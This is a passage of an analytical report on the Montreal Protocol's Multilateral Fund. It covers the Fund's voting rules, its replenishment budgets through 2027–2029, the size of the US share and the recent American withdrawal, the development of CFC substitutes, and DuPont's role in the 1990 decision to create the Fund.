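As that meeting approached in July 2026, the Protocol's Executive Secretary, Megumi Seki, said she hoped the parties would not have to vote, because they had never done so under the Protocol. The regional group eventually agreed on Azerbaijan. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Uzbekistan had offered an alternative candidate but supported Azerbaijan for the sake of consensus, and that the parties approved the choice by acclamation.

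Seki was talking about a meeting of the parties, although her remark, taken literally, means that the Executive Committee had never voted either. The episode is good evidence that governments strongly prefer consensus. It offers little evidence about the double majority, because the dispute was mainly within one regional group, not between donors and recipients.

### Whether an unused rule can matter

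A voting rule can affect negotiations even if nobody votes, because each side knows what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose all seven developing countries on the committee want to raise the cost limit for foam factories, and three donors agree. Under a simple two-thirds rule, they could stop negotiating and win the vote. Under the double majority, they would need a fourth donor, so they have a reason to propose a smaller increase. The other donors also have a reason to negotiate, because an increase could pass if one of them changed sides.

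The possibility of a vote also weakens a member that objects alone. Under consensus, any member, including the United States, can delay a decision, which gives it more influence than its single vote would. But if the other 13 members agree, they can eventually outvote it. Parties to the UN climate convention cannot do this for most decisions because they never adopted a voting rule.

The governments that designed the Fund clearly thought votes mattered. The White House made voting rights part of its offer, and developing countries objected to World Bank control before anyone knew how the committee would behave. Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo* describes a proposal in later negotiations for separate majorities of developed and developing countries at the Global Environment Facility.

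The committee might have worked much the same way under a different voting rule. Diplomats often avoid votes because they will need one another's help later, and a country that loses a vote may be slow to carry out the decision. The rule would go unused whether it encouraged compromise or nobody cared about it. Telling which was true would require evidence from inside the negotiations, such as a group withdrawing a proposal because it knew that four members of the other group would vote against it.

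The recent American withdrawal is a clearer test of whether shared control is enough to keep a donor paying. The United States had a seat on the committee in 2025, when it moved to withdraw money, and the other donors chose it again for 2026. Its vote and its protection against unwanted spending had not changed. The Green Climate Fund, whose board is also split equally between developed and developing countries, has had trouble collecting American pledges too.

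## How much donors were asked to pay

Donors to the Multilateral Fund have never had to pay much. About 50 governments together agreed to contribute between $400 million and $526 million in each three-year period from 1994 to 2026. A government can pay its share of that without raising taxes or making cuts that voters would notice. This is perhaps the simplest explanation for the Fund's payment record, but it doesn't explain well why the largest donor recently moved to withdraw money, when its contribution was a smaller part of its budget than in the 1990s.

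### The budgets since 1991

Each budget combines new contributions with carryover, the money left from the previous period. TEAP lists both up to 2026, and the Ozone Secretariat gives the figures for 2027–2029. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means there is no separate figure.

| Period | New contributions | Carryover | Interest | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240.0 | – | – | 240.0 |
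| 1994–1996 | 455.0 | 55.0 | – | 510.0 |
| 1997–1999 | 466.0 | 74.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 440.0 | 35.7 | – | 475.7 |
| 2003–2005 | 474.0 | 76.0 | 23.0 | 573.0 |
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 470.0 |
| 2009–2011 | 400.0 | 73.9 | 16.1 | 490.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 400.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 | 450.0 |
| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 64.0 | 6.0 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500.0 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 540.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | – | 540.0 |
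| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 10.7 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 360.0 | 335.0 | – | 695.0 |

Donors were asked to pay only the new contributions in each budget. The totals also include money carried over from earlier budgets, so adding them up would count some money twice.

The difference matters most for 2024–2026. IISD, the research institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin, described that budget as the largest ever. It was $425 million, or 79%, bigger than the one before. Donors supplied only $51 million of the increase, and nearly all the rest was carryover.

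These figures are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices have more than doubled since the early 1990s, so the $360 million agreed for 2027–2029 will buy less than the $240 million the Fund started with.

### What the United States paid

GAO reported that the United States expected to pay about $39 million a year to the Fund for 1997–1999. The federal government was then spending about $1.65 trillion a year, so its contribution was roughly one dollar in every 42,000 it spent.

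For 2024–2026, the rules cap any donor's share at 22% of new contributions, or $38.5 million a year. US federal spending in 2024 was about $6.75 trillion, so a full American share would have been about one dollar in every 175,000. The yearly bill had hardly changed in almost 30 years, while federal spending had quadrupled.

These fractions may understate how hard it is for officials to find the money, because it usually comes from a much narrower budget, such as foreign aid, where it competes with other programmes.

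### How the parties set the bill

The negotiation begins about a year ahead, when the parties tell TEAP, their expert panel, what to estimate. In November 2025 they asked TEAP to calculate the cost of complying with the treaty independently of the Fund's own business plan. They also asked it to use the costs of past projects as well as the Executive Committee's ceilings. This second instruction would tend to produce a higher figure.

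TEAP calculates how much of a chemical each country must give up to meet the legal deadlines, then multiplies that amount by a cost per kilogram for each industry. It takes 15% off the factory costs to allow for foreign ownership and adds an average of 9.6% for the agencies' expenses. It also includes money the Committee has already promised to approved plans.

In May 2026 TEAP estimated that the Fund would need the following for 2027–2029:

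| Purpose | Low estimate ($ million) | High estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing out HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Phasing down HFCs | 702 | 1,053 |
| National ozone offices and running the Fund | 129 | 129 |
| **Total** | **1,282** | **1,755** |

Much of the range for HFCs comes from timing. TEAP estimated the cost of the work from 2027 to 2035 and offered two ways to spread it. One puts $970–1,053 million into the first three years and the other $702–781 million, but both total between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion over the nine years. By choosing the lower figure for 2027–2029, donors would postpone part of the cost.

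The parties then bargain over the total. Once they agree how much carryover to use, they divide the new contributions among donors using the UN scale of assessments. This scale sets each country's share of the UN's regular budget, mainly by national income.

Developing countries pay into the UN budget but owe nothing to the Fund, so donors' shares of the Fund are larger than their UN shares. If donors together paid 70% of the UN budget, a donor paying 7% of that budget would owe about 10% of the Fund's new contributions, or $12 million a year for 2027–2029. The 22% cap keeps the United States' share from rising, because its UN share is already 22%, and the other donors make up the difference.

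### Promissory notes and exchange rates

A government can pay with a promissory note, which the Fund cashes later. This lets the government meet its pledge on time and spread the spending over several years. The Fund loses little by waiting, because its projects also take years to use their grants.

The parties set the budget in dollars, so without a fixed exchange rate, a government that raises taxes in euros or yen would not know in advance what its share would cost. Since the 2000–2002 budget, the parties have used a fixed rate for each three-year period. For 2024–2026, they used the average UN exchange rate over the first half of 2023.

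Suppose a donor owes $10 million a year and the fixed rate is €0.90 to the dollar. The donor pays €9 million every year whatever the current exchange rate, so the Fund bears the currency risk. If the euro falls to $1, the payment is worth only $9 million and the Fund is $1 million short. If the euro rises to $1.25, the payment is worth $11.25 million. The Fund's treasurer reports the gains and losses at each Executive Committee meeting.

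### Why the bill looked finite

Donors could expect their payments for phasing out each ozone-depleting chemical to end, because the treaty set deadlines. It required developing countries to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2010, and methyl chloroform and most uses of methyl bromide by 2015. They must cut HCFCs by 97.5% by 2030 and may use the remaining 2.5% until 2040, mainly to service old cooling equipment.

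The Fund's accounting also limited the bill. The Committee agrees a starting amount for each country's use of a chemical and deducts the reductions it funds from that amount. Once a country has an agreement to eliminate all its HCFCs, it can't request more money for them. It can later change its targets, but its grant stays the same. TEAP expects the cost of phasing out HCFCs to fall from at least $451 million in 2027–2029 to no more than $96 million in 2030–2032.

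The list of chemicals kept growing, from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs. As a result, new contributions never dropped below $400 million between 1994 and 2026, even though the Fund finished paying for one chemical after another. But donors had a say in every addition, because each one needed an amendment.

The Protocol sets no end date for HFCs. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, while ten others, including India and Saudi Arabia, must cut them by 85% by 2047. *Rwanda*, an allAfrica report (2026) on the funding talks in Kigali, gives TEAP's projected needs as $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600–700 million for 2033–2035. Although projected needs fall, most developing countries need to have cut HFCs by only 30% by 2035, which leaves more than half of the required reduction for later.

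### The arguments of 2025 and 2026

Donors entered the latest negotiations convinced that they had agreed to pay too much last time. According to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, the United States repeatedly said in November 2025 that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of the 2024–2026 budget.

The dispute became more technical the following July. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States called for estimates based on what countries actually used. TEAP had calculated the required cuts from each country's baseline, the figure against which the treaty measures reductions, because the parties had told it to.

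A cut from the baseline may not require a country to use less than it already does. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline is their average use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their HCFC baseline, an allowance for switching from HCFCs to HFCs. Suppose a country used an average of 100 units of HFCs and the allowance adds 40. Its baseline is 140, and the 10% cut in 2029 leaves it a limit of 126. It could use 26% more HFCs than its 2020–2022 average and still comply. Donors could reasonably object to paying for the 14-unit cut, since the country may never have to make it.

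Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon replied that developing countries' needs were growing and that the budget should match TEAP's estimate. Countries now have to finish phasing out HCFCs while they begin to reduce HFCs. Small countries also complained that training technicians and running a licensing system cost much the same however little of these chemicals a country uses. Cuba warned that the money for the first stage of HFC work was already insufficient.

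Some of TEAP's assumptions also made its estimate too low. TEAP left out the cost of project management units and deducted a full 15% for foreign ownership, which may be more than the Fund needs to deduct. Together these choices could have reduced the estimate by around 15%. On the other hand, TEAP assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029, which it admitted in July was optimistic.

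The parties asked for a revised estimate based on project costs and funding levels over the previous six years. The new range was $1.230–1.692 billion, only about 4% below the original at both ends.

In Kigali that November, the parties agreed on $695 million, which was 57% of the low estimate and 41% of the high one. To reach even the low estimate with the same carryover, donors would have needed to contribute $895 million in new money, about two and a half times what they agreed to contribute. The revised estimate had done little to narrow the gap between the two sides, and donors got most of what they wanted.

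The Ozone Secretariat described the $695 million replenishment as adequate and said it addressed the efficient use of unspent money. Many delegates disagreed, saying the sum did not reflect developing countries' real and growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

### Why so much money was left over

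Part of the carryover into 2024–2026 was deliberate, because the parties had decided at an extraordinary meeting to hold back $246 million from the 2018–2020 period until after 2023. If all of it went into the 2024–2026 budget, it made up 57% of the carryover. The record budget of $965 million therefore included money that the Fund could have used earlier.

The Executive Committee then approved projects much more slowly than the new budget allowed. In 2025 it approved $138.2 million, according to the Multilateral Fund: $57.8 million for HCFCs, $52.6 million for HFCs and $27.8 million for other work. An equal annual share of the three-year budget would have been $322 million. Low approvals matter more to the carryover than slow construction does, because money already approved is committed to a project and cannot be used for the next budget.

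There is good evidence that the immediate need was smaller than the budget. Developing countries' production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026). TEAP found that China and India were making far less HFC than their coming limits would allow, so it expected them to need only planning money for cutting production in 2027–2029.

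But delays also left money unused. By October 2026 the Committee had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, for a total of $174.5 million. At least 34 other developing countries had ratified the Kigali Amendment but had no approved plan. Their costs will probably come later, so a low total so far does not mean the final bill will be low.

Both causes contributed, and it is too early to say which was larger. If approvals catch up over the next few years, donors will have mistaken a delay for a lower need. The $111 million approved in mid-2026 suggests that approvals are catching up, since it was 80% of the total for all of 2025. The Committee usually meets twice a year, so if it approved $111 million at each meeting, it would approve $666 million over three years, close to the whole new budget.

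### Whether small sums kept donors paying

The low cost made payment easier, but it does not explain why some donors paid and others did not. The UN scale adjusts each donor's share to its national income, so no donor faced a bill it could not afford, yet 20 of the 51 still owed money at the end of 2003.

The recent American withdrawal is stronger evidence that a small bill is not enough to keep a donor paying. The full American share for 2024–2026 was about the same in dollars as in the late 1990s, and less than a quarter as large relative to federal spending. If the United States had paid mainly because the sum was affordable, it should have found it easier to continue. A small sum may even be easier to cut, because few people in the donor country depend on it.

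A small bill could still be necessary. The $965 million budget is a weak test of this because new contributions rose by only 11%. A sharp drop in the payment rate would suggest that donors had reached their limit, but even a complete payment record for those years could not show how they would react to a doubled bill, which the Fund has never asked them to pay. Climate finance is a better comparison because donors have promised much more.

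The size of the budget also depends partly on what donors are willing to pay. The double majority lets them block a budget they consider too high and then pay a smaller one in full. Donors could have an excellent payment record for the 2027–2029 budget and still leave developing countries short of money.

Bargaining helped keep the bill at this level, but so did the fact that replacing the chemicals was not very expensive. Otherwise, developing countries could not have met their CFC deadline on budgets of less than $600 million for each three-year period.

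## Substitute chemicals and the cost of switching

Replacing CFCs was affordable partly because companies could often do without a new chemical. A pump can deliver hair spray without a propellant, and a circuit board soldered in the right way doesn't need washing. Refrigerators, car air conditioners and insulation were harder, and companies were still testing replacement chemicals for them when donors agreed to create the Fund in 1990. They were doing so largely because of the treaty, which complicates the claim that it worked because substitutes already existed.

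### What replaced CFCs

Sprays were the easiest products to change. In 1974 they accounted for more than half of American use of the two main CFCs, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy. Manufacturers switched to hydrocarbon gases, pumps and roll-ons, and the government banned nearly all CFC propellants in 1978. According to Andersen and colleagues, Mexican companies switched too, because hydrocarbons were much cheaper. They made the sprays in open-air buildings, where the wind would carry away any leaking gas.

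Most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays, although European companies were already selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. These countries could therefore make their first cuts easily. Britain halved its CFC consumption between 1986 and 1989, almost ten years before the Protocol required it to, according to Hansard (1990). The United States had already made these easy cuts, and other uses of CFCs had grown since. The companies that reported their output made 812,522 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1974, less than 600,000 in 1982 and 806,476 in 1987.

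Electronics companies used another chemical, CFC-113, to wash off flux, the substance that helps solder stick to a circuit board. Solvents accounted for about 16% of world use of controlled CFCs, according to UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989). In January 1988, four months after the Montreal meeting, AT&T announced a water-based method that cleaned just as well. Other companies developed "no-clean" soldering, which needs no washing. They took part of the idea from Ford engineers in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants.

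How hard it was to replace CFCs in foam depended on the product. Half of America's disposable foam packaging already used hydrocarbons, and the rest moved to HCFC-22 in 1988 at about the same cost. Insulation was harder because the CFC stays inside the foam's bubbles and slows the flow of heat. In some foams, manufacturers could replace up to half of the CFC with water, with some loss of quality. Two HCFCs looked like full replacements but were still three to five years from sale, according to UNEP's *Executive Summaries of the Presentations* (1988), from a workshop in The Hague.

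Large cooling plants could already use ammonia or HCFC-22. HFC-134a was the best candidate for household refrigerators. Lambert Kuijpers of Philips told the workshop that toxicity tests and production problems would delay its full use until about 1994 or 1995. The chemical also needed a new lubricating oil and made refrigerators 5–6% less efficient in early tests.

Engineers at the workshop were only starting to discuss the hydrocarbons propane and butane for household refrigerators, because both gases are flammable. But a refrigerator needs very little gas and keeps it in a sealed circuit. In 1993 the German manufacturer Foron, with support from Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons.

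| Use | Available in 1987 | Added by 1990 | Came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprays | Hydrocarbons, pumps, roll-ons | – | HFC propellants |
| Electronics cleaning | Limited options | Water-based and no-clean methods | HCFC solvents |
| Food packaging | Hydrocarbon foam, paper, card | HCFC-22 foam | – |
| Insulation | Thicker materials such as fibreglass | Foam with less CFC | HCFC-141b, cyclopentane |
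| Household refrigerators | Nothing ready for mass production | Nothing ready for mass production | HFC-134a, hydrocarbons |
| Car air conditioners | Nothing ready for mass production | Recycling of CFC-12 | HFC-134a |
| Large cooling plants | Ammonia, HCFC-22 | – | HCFC-123, HFC-134a |

In 1989 UNEP's experts expected HCFCs and HFCs to take over as much as 40% of the CFC market by 2000. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to other fluorinated chemicals. Other technologies, better containment and abandoning inessential products accounted for the other 85%. Stephen Andersen helped run the phase-out at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so this is an insider's estimate, but it fits the history of sprays and solvents.

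### Why a known substitute helps a fund

A factory owner can apply for a grant to buy a machine that a supplier already sells. The secretariat can use the supplier's price to check the incremental cost, and donors can use it to estimate what similar factories will need. Afterwards, an inspector can see whether the owner has installed the new machine and scrapped the old one. These checks and estimates are not possible if the grant is for a technology that may never work.

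Prices for the new chemicals were very uncertain at first. CFCs cost between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, and UNEP's experts thought the substitutes would initially cost two to five times as much. A factory that used 40 tonnes a year at $1.50 a kilogram, and needed the same amount of the substitute, would pay $60,000 more a year at double the price and $240,000 more at five times the price. The Fund would pay this difference only for a transition period, but the grant could still vary fourfold depending on the substitute's price.

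The experts expected the world to halve its CFC use at little or no net cost, but their cost estimates for the remaining cuts varied widely. They also expected most of the new chemicals to become available only after 1993. Donors therefore promised to pay before anyone had a reliable price for the hardest part of the work, though they committed for only three years at a time.

A known price may have helped donors keep the promise they made in 1990, though it cannot explain why they made it. They paid less reliably in the early 1990s than later, when more of the substitutes were on the market. But the Fund's administration also improved over those years, so the timing does not show whether the known price or better administration mattered more.

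### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

According to a common account, chemical companies accepted limits on CFCs only after they had found replacements. Jehn repeats this account in a 2026 blog post on what climate negotiators can learn from the Protocol. If it is right, the governments in Montreal mostly agreed to a change that industry was ready to make anyway.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this account by counting patents and scientific articles. Chemists had known most of the candidate molecules for decades, but they had not worked out how to produce them cheaply, whether they were toxic or how to adapt equipment to them. Some companies began this research in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981 because the substitutes looked too expensive and there was little sign of new regulation.

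Dugoua chose 14 candidate substitutes and searched for their names in American patents and in journals published by Elsevier. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, a group of chemicals that includes benzene and formaldehyde. They have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She selected 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Her main method, called difference-in-differences, works like this:

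> Effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (comparison chemicals after 1987 − comparison chemicals before)

Subtracting the change in the comparison chemicals removes the effect of any general growth in chemical research. She also used synthetic control, which treats the 14 substitutes as one group and compares them with a weighted mix of pollutants that had a similar history before the treaty.

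| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | Extra articles a year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, for each substitute | 21 (almost 400% more) | 13 (over 500% more) |
| Synthetic control, for all 14 together | 84 (about 135% more) | 49 (about 177% more) |

The second method is probably the better guide to how much research increased, because the first counts a patent once for each substitute it names, and about 40% of the patents named more than one. Even on the lower estimate, patenting more than doubled.

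Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had kept finished inventions secret until the treaty gave them a market. If they had, patents would have jumped in the months after September 1987, but they rose gradually. DuPont and Allied did file some influential patents within weeks, which suggests they had a head start, but most of their patents came after 1989. Consumer pressure probably doesn't explain the increase either, because patents rose sharply for almost all the substitutes used in ways consumers never saw.

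The study is strong evidence against the idea that all the substitutes were ready in 1987, but it does not isolate the effect of the original treaty. Its estimates include the effects of the London and Copenhagen amendments and of the national laws that followed. Scientists also established in March 1988 that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and companies might have expected stricter national laws after that even without a treaty. Patents are also only a rough measure of progress, since many patented inventions never become products.

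Other evidence supports Dugoua's conclusion. Birmpili, then head of the Ozone Secretariat, wrote in *Montreal Protocol at 30* (2018) that alternatives in the 1980s either did not exist or seemed too costly or impractical. Before HFC-134a had full regulatory approval or was in commercial production, car makers jointly announced that they would adopt it as soon as it was available. This gave chemical companies the confidence to invest. By mid-1989 several were building plants for new HCFCs and HFCs, although final toxicity results were at least two years away.

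Easy replacements for CFCs in sprays and packaging made the modest cuts of 1987 acceptable, and those cuts gave companies a reason to develop substitutes for uses where CFCs were harder to replace. As research lowered the expected cost of switching, governments could agree to deeper cuts. UNEP's *Final Report* on talks in 1989 records that Mostafa Tolba of UNEP cited the experts' findings on technical feasibility when he proposed ending CFC production by the end of the century.

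By the time developing countries faced their first CFC limit in 1999, companies in rich countries had done much of the research and testing on CFC substitutes. So the Fund mostly had to pay for adopting the substitutes, which was far cheaper and more predictable than paying to invent them.

### Who controlled the technology

The new fluorinated chemicals belonged mainly to companies in rich countries. American owners held about 60% of the patents Dugoua counted, Europeans about 25%, Japanese about 12%, and the rest of the world only about 3%. These were all US patents, so the count probably exaggerates the American share.

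A refrigerator factory could buy HFC-134a from a foreign supplier, but a chemical company that wanted to make the gas needed the production technology, which Indian and South Korean firms had difficulty obtaining. In 1989, UNEP had noted that CFC producers such as China, India, South Korea and Brazil might want to make the substitutes, and it had listed the cost of access to technology among developing countries' concerns. Patents related to HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

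The Fund could pay for patents and royalties, but it could not force an owner to sell a licence. A company that saw an Indian manufacturer as a future competitor could refuse, or ask for more than the Executive Committee would approve. This was a serious weakness in the London bargain, which had promised developing countries technology as well as money even though private companies controlled much of the technology. Intellectual property was still disputed in the talks that led to the Kigali Amendment.

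The Fund's rules also affected which substitutes countries could choose. Donors set its budget to cover compliance with the treaty, so countries that wanted to move faster were unlikely to get extra money. According to Andersen and colleagues, most donors also refused to pay for energy efficiency because the Protocol did not require it. In some cases the Fund deducted energy savings from the grant. It has since set up separate funding for efficiency.

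Patents were a much smaller obstacle where companies replaced CFCs with something other than another fluorinated chemical. Propane and butane are common gases that any country can buy or produce. Electronics companies shared their cleaning methods with suppliers around the world. In Thailand, multinational companies making goods for export accounted for 80–90% of the use of ozone-depleting solvents, and they pledged to stop using them there within a year of stopping at home.

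Andersen and colleagues say that the Protocol's expert committee on refrigeration was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons and underestimated how safely engineers could use them. In 1994 UNIDO prepared eight refrigeration projects for developing countries, all of which used a hydrocarbon to make the insulation but HFC-134a as the coolant. Those factories stopped using CFCs but became dependent on a chemical that the treaty later restricted.

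### Substitutes that also had to go

Manufacturers knew early on that HCFCs might be temporary. Foam packaging made with HCFC-22 did about 95% less damage to ozone than packaging made with CFC-12, but still did some. Kuijpers warned in 1988 that companies would hesitate to redesign their equipment for HCFC-22 if they might soon have to redesign it again. The parties added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992.

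HFCs also turned out to be a temporary substitute. By 2016 global use was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and more people were buying cooling equipment. Some spray manufacturers also adopted HFCs with a strong warming effect, according to EPA's *Transitioning to Low-GWP Alternatives in Aerosols* (2016), although hydrocarbon propellants had been available for decades. The Ozone Secretariat says that without the Kigali Amendment, yearly HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

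The alternatives to HFCs include hydrocarbons, ammonia, carbon dioxide and a newer family of fluorinated gases called hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). HFOs warm the climate much less than HFCs, but some break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lasting pollutant. If governments restrict HFOs, factories that adopted them could have to convert again.

Changing the gas is no longer enough, because demand for air conditioning is growing quickly. The Ozone Secretariat also recommends better building design, fans and more efficient machines. These measures suit the Fund less well than factory conversions, because it is hard to say how much of a building's cost comes from the treaty, and there may be no old machine for an inspector to see destroyed.

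The recent fall in pledges shows that available substitutes are not enough to keep donors' contributions up. Alternatives to HFCs have improved, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Better substitutes make conversions cheaper, which could justify somewhat smaller pledges, but the new budget was far below even TEAP's low estimate.

### Progress without a good substitute

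Halons had no equivalent replacement in 1989, and UNEP's experts warned that a complete phase-out might increase the risk of fire. Even so, developed countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before that of any other ozone-depleting chemical. Most halon emissions came from testing and training, which users could stop. Water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment, and companies could keep copies of their data elsewhere. The remaining users could draw on existing stocks.

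Those stocks were so large that airlines saw little need to look for an alternative. Andersen and colleagues reported in 2018 that the industry would probably ask for an exemption when halon became scarce or expensive. In October 2026 the Ozone Secretariat still listed aviation among the areas of fire protection without fully viable alternatives. Airlines could not have used a larger grant to buy a product that did not exist, although money for research might have helped.

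The pesticide methyl bromide, by contrast, was fairly easy to replace, according to Jehn, but American farmers lobbied to keep it. The parties allowed exemptions where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". These exemptions delayed the phase-out by several years, although the disruption that farmers had predicted never happened.

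## Support from United States industry and government

American farmers fought to keep methyl bromide, but DuPont, the country's largest producer of CFCs, came to support the treaty. DuPont's support may be one reason the United States agreed to pay into the Fund. But business support alone was not enough to secure government funding. The government refused to back a new fund in May 1990, more than three years after DuPont had accepted international controls. In 2025 it moved to withdraw money while business groups were still defending the treaty.

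### The refusal and reversal of 1990

Britain, Japan, West Germany and France at first shared the American opposition to a new fund when the parties met in Helsinki in May 1989, according to Rowlands's *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with diplomats. Nicholas Ridley, the British environment secretary, wanted to know who would run the fund and what would happen if countries did not contribute.

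The expected cost then fell. Early estimates had ranged from $2 billion to $7 billion, but negotiators decided to count only incremental costs and to start with a three-year budget. An EPA study estimated that those three years would cost between $162 million and $262 million.

William Reilly, the head of the American EPA, and senior State Department officials supported some kind of fund. But John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff, and Richard Darman, the budget director, feared that a fund would set a precedent for talks on global warming. Sununu and Darman prevailed, and on 9 May 1990 the American delegation in Geneva announced that it opposed the fund.

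Cost was probably not the main objection. *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking*, an opinion article published in The Christian Science Monitor that June, put the American share at only $8–25 million a year. It also accused the administration of abandoning earlier commitments.

The White House gave way on 15 June. Rowlands says the reason is unclear, but lists pressure from Congress, environmental groups, industry and other governments. Time reported that Al Gore, then a senator, had called the refusal "pigheaded and obstinate". The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, warned Bush that everyone would suffer unless he changed his position. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that refusing to help would alienate China and India and keep them from signing the strengthened treaty, according to the Roanoke Times (1990).

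The evidence that DuPont helped to change Sununu's mind is weak. John Kristian Atchley, an American diplomat in Nairobi, told Rowlands in 1991 that DuPont officials had told Sununu that chemical companies would have a smaller market if developing countries could not afford the substitutes. This account is second-hand and does not show that the argument persuaded him. But it suggests that DuPont wanted the Fund itself, not just the treaty, and lobbied the official who was blocking it.

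### What the United States obtained

The White House set three conditions for supporting a fund: adequate scientific evidence of the problem, strong evidence that the treaty would solve it, and a "reasonable and predictable" cost. The preamble to the London Amendment used similar language, describing ozone depletion as a "scientifically established problem" and the size of the necessary funds as "predictable".

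The United States had to accept shared control instead of a fund run by the World Bank. Its other demands had mixed results:

| American position | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| The Fund must not set a precedent | Article 10 says the Fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental issues |
| Donors should use existing World Bank money | Contributions must be additional to other aid |
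| The United States should have a permanent seat | Donors treated it as a region of its own, which gave it a seat |

The committee's terms of reference do not mention the permanent seat, so it was an informal arrangement. Rowlands takes his account of the deal largely from *Ozone Diplomacy* by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator for the 1987 treaty. The two histories are therefore not independent evidence on this point.

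The clause against precedent was the one Sununu and Darman had most reason to want. It says the Fund is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. The clause could not stop developing countries from asking for a similar climate fund, but it gave American negotiators something to cite when they refused. Juan Antonio Mateos, Mexico's representative to UNEP, told Rowlands that most people thought the Fund had set a precedent anyway.

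The parties also had to decide whether contributions would be compulsory. Benedick writes that Mostafa Tolba of UNEP proposed "voluntary contributions on an assessed basis". A formula would set each donor's share, which the donor would have an implied obligation to pay. This compromise made the Fund easier for reluctant governments to accept, but made an unpaid contribution harder to treat as an ordinary debt.

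The American government soon went from opposing the Fund to asking for a larger one. By November 1992, Reilly was saying that the Fund would need $400–600 million for 1994–1996 (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

### What producers stood to gain

DuPont's interest in developing countries was part of a wider plan to replace CFCs with more profitable chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace this plan in *There's Money in the Air*, with help from company officials. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's. But CFCs were a cheap bulk product, and large customers could demand discounts.

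The United States acted alone when it banned CFC sprays in 1978, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result. They had more factory capacity than they needed, so they struggled to raise prices. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

Another domestic ban was a real possibility. The Clean Air Act of 1977 allowed EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health, without proof that the damage was happening. In 1980 EPA proposed extending the controls beyond sprays, and DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the extension.

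The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and the threat of regulation faded until scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. EPA officials then said only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and Kevin Fay, director of the Alliance, concluded that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international limits, and DuPont announced the same position soon after.

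An international limit suited American producers better than a domestic one because it would also restrict European producers and would probably be weaker. EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, whereas DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut by the end of the century.

It would also create a market for substitutes. DuPont expected these to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were available. Suppose a company sells 1,000 tonnes of a CFC at $1.50 a kilogram, for $1.5 million. After a ban, 60% of its customers switch to other methods and the rest buy its substitute at five times the price. The company then sells 400 tonnes for $3 million.

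The gain depended heavily on the price of the substitutes. If they sold for twice as much as CFCs, the lower end of the range that UNEP's experts expected, the same company would earn only $1.2 million. The substitutes also cost more to make, but DuPont still expected higher profit margins because few competitors had the engineering skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop them.

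The Fund could extend this market to countries whose factories would otherwise have kept using CFCs. The London agreement also protected the producers' technology, because governments rejected compulsory licensing. Grist, an environmental magazine, later accused the United States of helping American industry by blocking efforts to make the Fund favour alternatives without fluorocarbons. But the American government also wanted to keep costs down, so its position does not prove that it was acting for DuPont.

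### Profit, science and regulation

DuPont has always given a different explanation for its decision, saying that it committed in 1988 to ending CFC production because of the science. That March, an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced its phase-out within about a week. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

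This account may be true of that week, but it omits the two years before it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, so the panel's report only brought the phase-out forward. Figures in Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) support them. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided to revive the research in 1986, before governments had signed the Protocol. It then committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company.

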